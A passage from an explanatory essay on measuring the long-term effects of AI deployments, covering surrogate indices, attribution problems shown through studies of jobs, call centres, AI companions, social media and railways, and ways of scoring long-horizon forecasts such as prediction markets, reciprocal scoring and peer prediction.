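But researchers know that six quarters were enough only because they could check the estimate against the actual nine-year average. Someone who had stopped after three quarters would have estimated 4.2 points and could not have told from those data that the figure was too low. Without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data were consistent with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. The conditions were also favourable, because the historical data came from the same state and period, and the early quarters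 were themselves part of the nine-year average.

Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a library of indices that have matched long-run results in several studies. If six quarters of employment data predicted the long-run results of many job-training programmes, a ministry could reasonably rely on them for the next one. However, researchers could not check an index for the effect of AI tutors on adult earnings until at least one group of pupils had grown up.

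The index did less well across a wider range of programmes. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared the index's estimates with the actual results of nine long-running trials in developing countries. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever statistical method the researchers used to build it. An underestimate of that size would miss a third of a true effect of 0.15 standard deviations.

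Bernard and colleagues suggest that the underestimate came partly from missing proxies. For example, a cash grant might help a family in ways that an early survey did not ask about. The bias was no smaller when the formula predicted historical outcomes more accurately, so a good fit to past data does not guarantee a good estimate. There was some evidence that simpler programmes had less bias, but the evidence on longer horizons was inconclusive.

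The researchers suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That works for programmes whose unmeasured effects are mostly good. If an AI tutor's unmeasured effects are mostly bad, as in the homework example, the index will be too high, and a ministry that treated it as a lower bound would make the error worse. Nine trials of development programmes can't show whether an AI tutor's unmeasured effects are mostly good or mostly bad.

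Education research also has the missing-proxy problem. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog points out that education researchers typically report gains in test scores, but people want to know whether the children will find better jobs and avoid poverty. Effects on test scores can differ from effects on these later outcomes. Project STAR, an experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s, randomly assigned young children to classes, and the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues later followed them into adulthood. Children in better classes had higher test scores at the end of the year. Most of this advantage had disappeared from their scores a few years later, but they still earned more as young adults.

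One explanation is that good classes also taught things like effort and self-control, which lasted longer than the gains in reading and mathematics. An index based on the children's later test scores would have predicted almost no adult benefit, while one based on their kindergarten scores would have done better. Running an experiment longer therefore doesn't necessarily improve the estimate if the proxy stays the same. The AI tutor could produce the opposite pattern, where test scores stay high while some unmeasured ability declines.

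### What newer methods can repair

Much of the work on making the surrogate index more reliable deals with hidden confounders, such as determination. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, use extra variables that give indirect information about the confounder. They tested this method on Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. In the randomised trial, the programme raised weekly earnings in the fourth year by $15.30. The standard index, based mainly on earnings and employment in years two and three, estimated a gain of only $7.05.

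Job Corps is difficult for the standard index because participants earn less while they are training. In most data, low early earnings predict low later earnings, partly because less able people tend to earn less in both periods. The index therefore counted some of the earnings lost to training as a sign of low ability. Hung and Chen used two background facts, whether people had a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language, to help separate the effects of training and ability. Their estimate was $16.43, much closer to the trial's result.

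The correction made the estimate less precise. Its 95% range runs from about $1 to $32 a week, which includes both a trivial gain and one twice the real size. The test also guaranteed that the two data sets were comparable, because the researchers made their "historical" data by randomly splitting the trial in half. The method still assumes that the programme affects later earnings only through the proxies. If the programme affects earnings in some other way, the method can't detect it, because no data set records both who had the programme and their later earnings.

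Companies that run many experiments can also use the method of Bibaut and colleagues, which uses past randomised experiments to estimate how a change in the proxy affects the long-run outcome. Because each change was assigned at random, determined and undetermined people were equally common in both groups, so determination can't explain the difference between the groups. With further assumptions, the method can allow for some effects that bypass the main proxies, provided other short-run measures reflect them.

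Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) drop the surrogacy assumption in *Many Hands Make Light Work*. Their method finds past experiments whose early effects followed a similar path to those of the new experiment, and uses the later effects in those past experiments to predict the new one's. They tested it on 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, predicting effects on day 55 from the first 20 days, and it was more accurate than comparable methods that rely on surrogacy. To predict an AI tutor's effects after 25 years this way, an education ministry would need a large collection of finished 25-year experiments, including some on similar products.

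Measurement error has a simpler remedy. A single test is a noisy measure of what a pupil can do, and noise pulls the estimated effect towards zero. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, show that with k equally noisy proxies of one underlying ability, the share of the true effect that remains is

k × V / (k × V + N)

where V is the variance of the ability and N is the variance of the noise in each proxy. If V and N are equal, one test recovers half of the effect and nine tests recover 90%. This assumes that the noise in each test is independent of the others and that the ability carries the tutor's whole effect on earnings. Nine tests of mathematics would still miss a loss of friendships.

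For treatments that continue, Tran et al. propose using the experiment to learn how people change from one period to the next, with and without the treatment, and projecting those changes forward. This avoids the surrogacy assumption but requires the pattern of change to stay the same. The method suits online services better than children's education, because a year of data on seven-year-olds doesn't show how the tutor affects 16-year-olds. Even an experiment with pupils of every age would not show what happens once they start work.

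A statistical test can fail to detect errors in a surrogate index. Chen examined one such test using a retailer's marketing email experiment with 64,000 customers. The index was off by about 25%, and its 95% ranges contained the right answer only 7% of the time, but the test detected a problem in just 11% of the random samples Chen drew. It did detect the problem in an advertising experiment with 14 million users. The test also needs long-run outcomes for some of the people in the experiment, which a ministry launching an AI tutor would not have for decades.

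Sigerson and colleagues conclude that "there is simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". Companies need such experiments to learn which proxies work and to check the ones they already use, and the experts thought even a few were valuable. A ministry could follow this advice by introducing the tutor first in randomly chosen schools and tracking pupils in all of them for as long as possible. After five years, it could check whether the index had predicted the results by then, and correct its forecasts for later years. But it would have to withhold the tutor from the remaining schools to keep the comparison going, and their pupils would miss the benefit if the tutor turns out to help.

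## Attributing a delayed outcome to one AI deployment

Suppose the education ministry waits the full 25 years. Its former pupils are now 35, tax records show what they earn, and a survey finds that they score 3 points lower on a reasoning test than 35-year-olds did before the AI tutor arrived. To work out how much of the drop the tutor caused, the ministry still has to estimate how they would have scored without it, which can get harder as the years pass.

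### Why waiting is not enough

When a product is widely used, there are few non-users to compare its users with. If 95% of pupils have an AI tutor, the other 5% are likely to be unusual, for example because they are seriously ill or because their parents distrust technology. Researchers are then left to compare the pupils with earlier generations or with pupils in other countries, who differ in many other ways.

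A system can also affect people who never use it. Suppose half the country's pupils have the tutor and earn 500 a year more because of it, partly by winning jobs that other people would have got. The other half earn 200 a year less. Comparing the two groups gives a gap of 700, but the average effect on the whole generation is (500 − 200) ÷ 2 = 150. Spillovers can also hide an effect. If teachers respond to the tutor by setting everyone harder work, the whole class may improve, and a comparison within the class will miss the improvement.

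Developers also release many similar systems around the same time. Suppose AI tutoring of any kind lowers reasoning scores by 4 points, and three-quarters of the pupils would have used a rival product if the ministry had bought nothing. The ministry's tutor then lowered the average score by only 1 point. Withdrawing any one developer's product would have made little difference, even though the products together did a lot of harm.

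An AI tutor changes over the years a pupil uses it. If the developer updates it every four weeks, a pupil will use about 156 versions in 12 years of school. Any harm to the pupil may have come from a few months when the tutor gave away answers too readily. The average effect of all 156 versions would not identify those months or show whether the current version is safe.

People often choose whether and how much to use an AI system. Determined pupils may spend more time with the tutor and would probably have earned more even without it, so determination is a confounder here too.

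Recessions, curriculum changes and other events will also affect the pupils over 25 years. An event that affects users and non-users equally does not bias a comparison between them. But if the ministry introduced the tutor in cities first, and a recession then hit cities hardest, the tutor would look worse than it was.

Finally, some effects need several causes at once. Suppose schools with the tutor also cut teaching hours. Neither change does any harm by itself, but together they lower reasoning scores by 6 points, because no teacher notices which pupils can't work alone. Either removing the tutor or restoring the teaching hours would have prevented the whole loss, so adding the two effects gives 12 points, twice the actual loss. The ministry could blame each change for 3 points, but that split would be a convention that data couldn't confirm.

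### AI and entry-level jobs

Most of these obstacles appear in the dispute over whether AI is reducing jobs for young people. The table compares updated or fuller versions of the three studies that Karger and colleagues reviewed: Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), and a report by the Budget Lab at Yale, which its researchers summarised for Brookings.

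| Study | Data | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees, to June 2026 | Occupations more and less exposed to AI, by age group | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, linked to official records to December 2024 | Workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots, and those that did not | No average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2% |
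| Yale Budget Lab, in Brookings | The mix of occupations in the American workforce | The 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and earlier periods | Broad stability |

The 19% comes from a simple calculation. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

The counterfactual is that, without AI, exposed occupations would have grown as fast as the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal. They report that the two groups had diverged at times before ChatGPT, and that the gap shrinks after adjusting for education. Spillovers could also exaggerate the gap, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a less exposed job counts as a loss in the first group and as growth in the second.

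The timing is also in dispute. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the decline started too early for ChatGPT to be the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall was more than a return to normal. Another possible cause is a weak job market for young people in general. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) points to a slowdown in seasonal hiring of teenagers, in work that AI barely affects. But a general slowdown explains the gap only if it hit exposed occupations harder. Rising interest rates could have had that effect, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. AI seems likely to have caused part of the gap, but the data don't show how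 much.

The Danish study has the advantage of data on who actually adopted AI. Early-career employment fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, which is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt chatbots and then hire fewer juniors.

However, workers in the comparison workplaces used AI too. About 40% of workers had used chatbots at work where employers did nothing to promote them, compared with 93% where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people. Because the difference is 53 percentage points, if chatbot use reduced some outcome by 4% for each user, even this comparison would show a difference of only about 2%. Some workers who had never used a chatbot also reported new tasks because of AI. A firm may also stop hiring juniors before it adopts AI, because it expects AI to do their work soon. The Danish records end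 in December 2024, before the American gap grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026.

The Yale result conflicts with the payroll study less than it appears. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no economy-wide job losses either. If young people in exposed occupations were 3% of the workforce, an 11% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by about 0.3%, which would hardly change the mix of occupations. A later Yale assessment, from June 2026, found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

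Unemployment rates by occupation can miss graduates who have never had a job, because American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the occupations most exposed to AI and 0.85 points in the least exposed. But the payroll data suggest that the employment gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, which these unemployment rates would largely miss.

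All these studies estimate the effect of AI in general. One product's effect was easier to isolate just after ChatGPT's release, when ChatGPT had few rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of an online labour platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months. A similar study today would have to separate ChatGPT's effect from those of several competitors that do much the same work.

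### Call centres

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the world's call-centre workforce 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the Philippines, where call centres are a major employer, the industry association reports that contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million.

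Both figures can be right, because the total can rise in one country while it falls worldwide. Revelio Labs finds that the decline began in high-income countries, and companies there may have cut jobs at home while sending more work to the Philippines. The Philippine figure also includes business services other than answering calls. Neither figure is an estimate of AI's effect.

Revelio Labs provides better evidence by comparing call-centre jobs with other office work. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment followed the trend in other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. This makes a general recession an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out changes specific to call centres, such as customers moving from phone calls to apps.

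The Philippine growth could also hide losses, because the industry might have grown faster without AI. The wider outsourcing industry once aimed to employ 2.5 million people by 2028, and has since cut its best-case target to 2.14 million. If it reaches 2.14 million, the estimated loss will be 360,000 jobs with the old target as the counterfactual, and zero with the new one. The economist JC Punongbayan, writing in The Straits Times, thinks the old target was partly just too ambitious. Punongbayan also says that American proposals to discourage offshoring may lead clients to postpone expansion even before the proposals become law, which could later look like an effect of AI.

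### AI companions and loneliness

A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found more loneliness among those who used AI as a friend. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) quotes the researchers' warning that they cannot tell which causes which. AI companions might leave less time for people, or lonely people might turn to AI for company. Something else could also cause both. For instance, moving to a new town might leave a teenager lonely and with more free evenings to spend with a chatbot.

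Following the same people over time helps a little. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other people. But a person whose friends move away might start talking to a chatbot more and later become unhappier without the chatbot causing either change. Only 439 people answered the second survey, and the paper's statistical correction for dropouts depends on assumptions about why they left.

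Experiments can test whether AI use affects loneliness, rather than the reverse, and two recent ones disagree. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI for two weeks and compared them with 319 others. Loneliness fell more among those who gave it up (p = 0.028), but the 95% confidence interval implied by that p-value runs from about a tenth of the estimated effect to nearly twice it. The second experiment assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games, and found no overall effect on loneliness, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

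Both results may be correct. Taking AI away from people is different from telling people to talk to a companion, since those who seek one out may respond differently from those assigned to it. The second experiment also had only about 90 people in each group, so a simple comparison would miss an effect of 0.2 standard deviations roughly three times in four. The first experiment is reasonable evidence that AI use adds to some people's loneliness over two weeks, but neither experiment shows how having an AI friend from the age of 15 to 40 affects a person.

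### Social media and teenagers

Researchers have had far longer to study social media, and they still disagree about its effect on teenagers. Depression among American teenagers began rising in the early 2010s, as smartphones spread. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that a childhood spent on phones caused much of the rise, citing its timing, the larger increase among girls and similar trends in other countries. In a review of the book in *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers replied that most studies find small or mixed associations, and that teenagers who already have problems may use social media differently. In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies found that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population.

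*The Association between Adolescent Well-being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019), one of the best-known studies on the sceptical side, used surveys of more than 355,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. Heavy use alone is therefore unlikely to separate most unhappy teenagers from happy ones. But the study compared teenagers who all lived in a world with social media. If the harm comes from everyone's friends moving online, a teenager who stays off the platforms may suffer as much as one who uses them, and this comparison would miss it.

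Deactivation experiments have the same limitation. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, and their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. A later experiment with about 35,000 users, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), found improvements of 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram over six weeks. These experiments convincingly estimate the effect of an adult leaving while everybody else stays, but they don't show how teenagers would have fared if the platforms had never existed.

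The effect of one person giving up a product can differ greatly from the effect of everyone giving it up. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) found that American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed, but would have paid an average of $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. The average student therefore valued TikTok while others were using it, but would have preferred that nobody at the university did.

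Facebook opened to American colleges in stages from 2004, which allowed researchers to study its effect on whole communities. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, compared colleges that had Facebook with colleges still waiting for it, and found that its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Because most of a college's students got access together, the estimate includes effects on friends. But these students were using a website that had no news feed for most of the rollout and that few people could open on a phone. The study is therefore strong evidence that early Facebook did some harm, but much weaker evidence about TikTok's effect on 13-year-olds.

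### Railways and American growth

An estimate of a technology's impact can depend on what people assume would have happened without it, even a century later with the data collected. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how much the American economy of 1890 would have lost without railways. From the extra cost of moving farm products by water and wagon, he put the loss at 2.7% of national income. But Americans would presumably have built something else instead, and when Fogel allowed for about 5,000 miles of new canals and for better roads, the loss fell to 1.8%.

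Donaldson and Hornbeck returned to the question in a 2016 paper with the same main title. They measured each county's "market access", which is greater when a county can reach many large markets cheaply, and estimated how farmland values responded as railways improved that access. They then estimated that removing every railway in 1890 would have reduced the value of farmland by 60%.

That effect sounds far larger than Fogel's mainly because the units differ. Farmland produced only a small part of national income, so Donaldson and Hornbeck's loss works out at 3.2% of that income each year, fairly close to Fogel's 2.7%. They disagree more about how well canals could have replaced railways. In Donaldson and Hornbeck's model, Fogel's proposed canals would have recovered only 13% of the loss, leaving it at about 2.8%, well above Fogel's 1.8%. Fogel assumed that farms within about 40 miles of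 a waterway could carry on without railways, but in Donaldson and Hornbeck's model those farms lose too, because railways had connected them to many more markets.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg's *Growth Off the Rails* (2024) gives a much larger estimate of the railways' effect because it includes manufacturing and allows for inefficiencies that had kept many firms smaller than they should have been. Without railways, which helped these firms expand, the economy's productivity would have been about a quarter lower.

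These researchers are all studying an outcome that has already happened, but they disagree about how Americans would otherwise have moved their goods and what kind of economy they would have had. In 25 years, the ministry will also have to choose what to compare the outcome with. It could compare the tutor with a world without AI, a rival's tutor, or the teachers it could have hired for the same money, and each comparison would give a different effect.

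### What makes attribution easier

The best time to prepare for attribution is before the release. In a staggered rollout, an AI tool can go to randomly chosen schools first and to others later, so the schools still waiting serve as a comparison. One company gradually introduced an AI assistant to its customer-support staff, which let researchers estimate that it raised productivity by 15%.

Comparing schools in a staggered rollout can be misleading if the effect grows with use. Suppose the tutor raises scores by 1 point for each year a school has it. Group A starts in year 1 and group B in year 3. During year 3, both groups improve by 1 point, so comparing B with A would suggest that the tutor did nothing for B. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing B only with schools that have not started. But once every school has the tutor, that comparison is impossible, and the ministry can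 only learn the effect of getting it earlier.

A permanent holdout group solves that problem, because some randomly chosen people never get the product. It has to be large to detect a modest effect. A common rule for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

If earnings have a standard deviation of 25,000 and the tutor adds 800 a year, each group needs about 15,600 people to detect the difference. To limit spillovers, the ministry would have to hold out whole schools, which increases the number needed because pupils at the same school tend to have similar earnings later. With 100 pupils per school and 5% of the variation in earnings lying between schools, each group needs about six times as many people, or 93,000. If half of the held-out pupils then use a rival tutor that works equally well, the difference in average earnings halves and the number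 needed quadruples to about 370,000.

Where the ministry can't keep people away from a product, it can randomise access to it. For example, it could give free subscriptions by lottery. If 70% of winners use the tutor and 50% of losers do, and the winners later earn 160 a year more on average, the estimated effect of using it is

160 ÷ (0.70 − 0.50) = 800 a year

Assigning subscriptions by lottery removes the bias from users selecting themselves, provided the subscription affects earnings only through use of the tutor. The estimate applies to pupils who used the tutor because of the lottery, and they may differ from the keenest users. Detecting an earnings gap of 160 instead of 800 also requires 25 times as many people.

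A registry would record which version of the tutor each school used and when. Australia's registry of artificial joints showed that patients with one model of metal hip needed repeat operations unusually often, and the manufacturer recalled that model worldwide in 2010. Without a record of which patient had received which model, its failures might have been hidden in the average for all hips. A registry would help less with the tutor. An artificial hip stays the same for years and a repeat operation is an obvious sign of failure, whereas a pupil would have used about 156 versions of the tutor, and poor reasoning at 35 has many possible causes.

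The ministry could combine the registry with a lottery by sending each update to randomly chosen schools a few weeks early. It would then learn whether that version changed how pupils worked during those weeks. But it probably couldn't trace any difference in those pupils' earnings at age 35 to a few weeks with one version.

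## Scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

Suppose an adviser tells the education ministry in 2026 that the AI tutor has a 20% chance of making adults worse at reasoning by 2056. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts, but nobody can calculate it until the outcome is known. By then the adviser may have retired, and the ministry will have made its decision decades earlier. Researchers have proposed several ways to reward or check such forecasts sooner.

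### Long-dated markets

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay 1 dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract trades at 0.60, people usually read the price as a 60% chance. This works only if the payment comes soon. At 4% interest, 1 dollar in 30 years is worth

1 ÷ 1.04^30 ≈ 0.31

today, so a trader who is 95% sure of the event should pay at most 0.95 × 0.31 ≈ 0.29. Anyone who read that price as a probability would think the event unlikely.

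There may not even be a price. Each contract needs one person to bet on the event and another to bet against it, and their stakes must add up to the dollar that the winner collects. If the second trader is 95% sure that the event won't happen, their stakes will total only $0.58. Even if both traders were certain of being right, the total would be $0.62. By the same arithmetic, two people who only want to make money and plan to hold their contracts to the end should not agree to a bet lasting 18 years or more. Someone might still buy in the hope of selling at a higher price later, but that profit depends on what other traders come to think.

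The cost of waiting for payment can lower prediction market prices even within a year. Polymarket offered a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, and for months "no" traded at about 0.96. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, point out that buyers at that price earned about 4.2% for locking up their money for most of the year, so the price is compatible with near certainty that he would not return. They examined Polymarket contracts priced at 0.90 or more for at least a week and found that prices were lower the further away the payment was. Correcting for the cost of waiting removed 48–88% of this pattern. The correction may be too large, because distant events can also be less certain.

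The prices of "yes" and "no" add up to 1 dollar, so if the likely side is too cheap, the unlikely side is too expensive. Long waits therefore push prices towards 50%. In an earlier study of 1,787 markets, Page and Clemen estimated the distortion at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points.

Paying interest on stakes should help, because traders lose nothing by waiting if they earn as much as they would elsewhere. Kalshi, another large market, pays a variable rate, recently 3.5%, and Polymarket pays 4% on certain markets to "keep long-term pricing accurate". Both policies are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on long contracts. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) instead simulated a market with language models as traders. Delaying the payout from four days to two years distorted prices by only 0.72 percentage points. Interest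 removed about 83% of the longer wait's effect on accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%.

Language models may trade more rationally than people, though, and two years is much shorter than 30. Interest of 4% is also too low for some traders. A trader who expects to earn 7% a year from shares would still pay only about 0.40 for the 30-year contract, despite being 95% sure of the event.

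Even in a market with perfect interest payments, prices reflect only what traders believe. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices became more accurate as markets approached closing. Traders setting a price 30 years before closing have very little of the information that makes late prices more accurate.

A market also can't settle a contract on the tutor's effect, because nobody will observe what would have happened otherwise. It could instead offer two contracts, one on adult reasoning if the ministry adopts the tutor and one on adult reasoning if it doesn't, and cancel the one whose condition isn't met. But the difference between the two prices need not equal the tutor's effect. If ministries tend to adopt tutors when results are already falling, traders will expect worse reasoning where the tutor is adopted, even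 if they think it helps.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. An organiser recruits people with strong records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Payment doesn't depend on the outcome, so nobody has to wait for it, and the method also works for counterfactuals.

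If three forecasters win a prize only when they agree, they may all settle on an easy answer, such as zero. To counter this, the researchers include people who are known to work hard on their forecasts. The other forecasters then expect careful answers from these people and have to work hard themselves to match them.

In June 2021, the researchers tested the method on ten questions that would resolve within a month, about topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups, each with a different way of winning a $100 bonus. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower numbers are better.

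| How people could win the bonus | Error of central forecasts | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Being close to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Being close to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw (control group) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Central forecasts were about as accurate under reciprocal scoring as under ordinary scoring, and clearly more accurate than with no scoring. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse once the comparison also included people's estimates of how high or low the result might be.

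This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but the test left out the most worrying part of a 30-year forecast, which is that nobody would be scored against the outcome. The 17 superforecasters on the panel were competing for an accuracy prize, so the people everyone else was trying to match still had a reason to predict the outcome correctly. In a forecast for 2056, the two groups would only be predicting each other. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, adds that participants may have assumed that superforecasters would be much closer to the truth than they were, which would have given them an unusually strong reason to be honest.

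The researchers' second study was closer to real use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19 and how 13 policies would change them. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, but they underestimated deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

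Reciprocal scoring can't penalize an error like that, because both teams made it. If the other team's median for 2021 was also near 110,000, a forecaster who said 317,000 would have been much closer to the truth but earned less than one who said 110,000. The teams' agreement on policies isn't reassuring either. Their combined forecasts ranked a three-week stay-at-home order first among single policies, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though these studies often looked at less strict versions.

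Information that only one person has can also go unused. A forecaster who finds an obscure but important report has no reason to use it unless the other team is likely to find it too. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But that team's median forecast won't move unless whoever finds the report persuades many teammates.

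When forecasters are rewarded for matching a group's forecast, the choice of group can determine their answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. Someone paid to match either group's median would do best to give that group's figure, whatever they believe. The participants who were best at predicting other people's views also gave lower estimates of every risk. Giving those participants more weight would lower the overall estimate, but there is no evidence yet that this would make it more accurate.

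In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend supplementing ordinary scores with scores that can be calculated before the outcome is known. They accept that the gains may be limited to the next one to five years.

### Self-resolving markets and peer prediction

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that pays out without ever learning the outcome. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few participants get a flat fee, and the final forecast stands in for the truth when the organiser pays everyone else. If q is a participant's forecast and r is the final one, the score is

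r × ln(q) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − q)

and the payment depends on how much this improves on the previous participant's score. Suppose the forecast stands at 20%, a participant raises it to 40%, and the market closes at 50%. The score rises from −0.92 to −0.71, so the participant earns 0.20. Someone who merely repeats the previous forecast earns nothing.

The researchers prove that each participant does best by being honest if everyone else is honest, provided that participants start from the same prior and their information is independent given the outcome. Experts on AI tutors are unlikely to meet the second condition because most will have read the same few trials. If those trials are misleading, each new participant will confirm the mistake.

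Experiments with simpler self-resolving markets are mildly encouraging. In one that Lehmann reviews, people each saw a few draws from an urn and estimated its share of black balls, and a self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one. But many participants failed the comprehension check and may not have realised that their market worked differently. The task was also an easy case, because drawing balls from an urn gives people independent information. In a smaller experiment with 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

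These markets are a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that reward people based on how their answers compare with other people's. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and found the evidence for them "sparse and weak". In one experiment, online workers playing a repeated game soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more than true ones, and people paid a flat fee were more honest. That game was easy to cheat at and honesty took no effort, so the result may not apply to difficult forecasts. Another method, the Bayesian truth serum, is so complicated that most experiments told people honesty would pay best instead of explaining the scoring. This made answers more honest, but the claim would probably have worked just as well if the scoring method had not been used.

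The best evidence for peer scores is that they help identify good forecasters early. Atanasov and colleagues, whose work Lehmann describes, used data from two past tournaments. They scored forecasts on open questions against the crowd's combined forecast, and forecasts on closed questions against the outcome. Together, these scores were better than past results alone at predicting which forecasters would be most accurate, especially when few questions had closed. The method worked much better in one tournament than in the other, and nobody has explained why.

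Peer scores should identify good forecasters when the crowd is roughly right, but they can rate good forecasters as poor when the crowd is wrong. In the XPT, superforecasters put the chance of AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at 2.3%. Anyone who had said 60% would have looked like a poor forecaster until it happened.

### Letting a later panel decide

Some questions have no clear test even after the date has passed, such as whether AI progress has been "rapid". For these, an organiser can ask forecasters to predict what a panel of experts will say when the time comes. In 2025, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of its panellists would, at the end of 2030, pick each one as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, reported these predicted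 shares of panellists as the probabilities of the scenarios.

In November 2025, a critic objected online that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Likewise, two people who expect 30% of panellists to choose slow progress would both answer 30%, even if one is 51% sure of it and the other is 99% sure.

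Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that every panellist will recognise it, and no chance that any panellist will choose "rapid" otherwise. Another is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of panellists to call it rapid anyway. Both can answer 23%, though the second gives the rapid scenario no chance.

The critic also asked what a forecaster should answer if they see a 51% chance of unmistakably rapid progress and a 49% chance of hardly any. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is 51%, but the most likely share is 100%. The better answer is 51% if forecasts are scored by squared error and 100% if they are scored by absolute error.

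One of the institute's researchers first defended reporting the answers as probabilities, arguing that asking people to predict the panel's view makes it possible to reward their answers. By early December, the institute had accepted the criticism and changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The critic was right, since the share and the probability are the same only if the panel is sure to be unanimous. Anyone can still check the corrected forecast in 2030, but it is a forecast of opinion. If the education ministry asked a panel in 2056 whether the tutor had harmed reasoning, the panel would face all the problems of attribution, and forecasters would be predicting how it would deal with them.

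### Consistency checks

Some errors are visible straight away because the forecasts break the rules of probability. Suppose an adviser gives a 30% chance that AI tutors will replace most teachers by 2040, but only a 20% chance that they will do so by 2050. Anything that happens by 2040 has also happened by 2050, so at least one number is wrong.

Changing both forecasts to 25% would improve the adviser's total Brier score however things turn out:

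| What happens | Score for 30% and 20% | Score for 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by 2040 | 1.130 | 1.125 |
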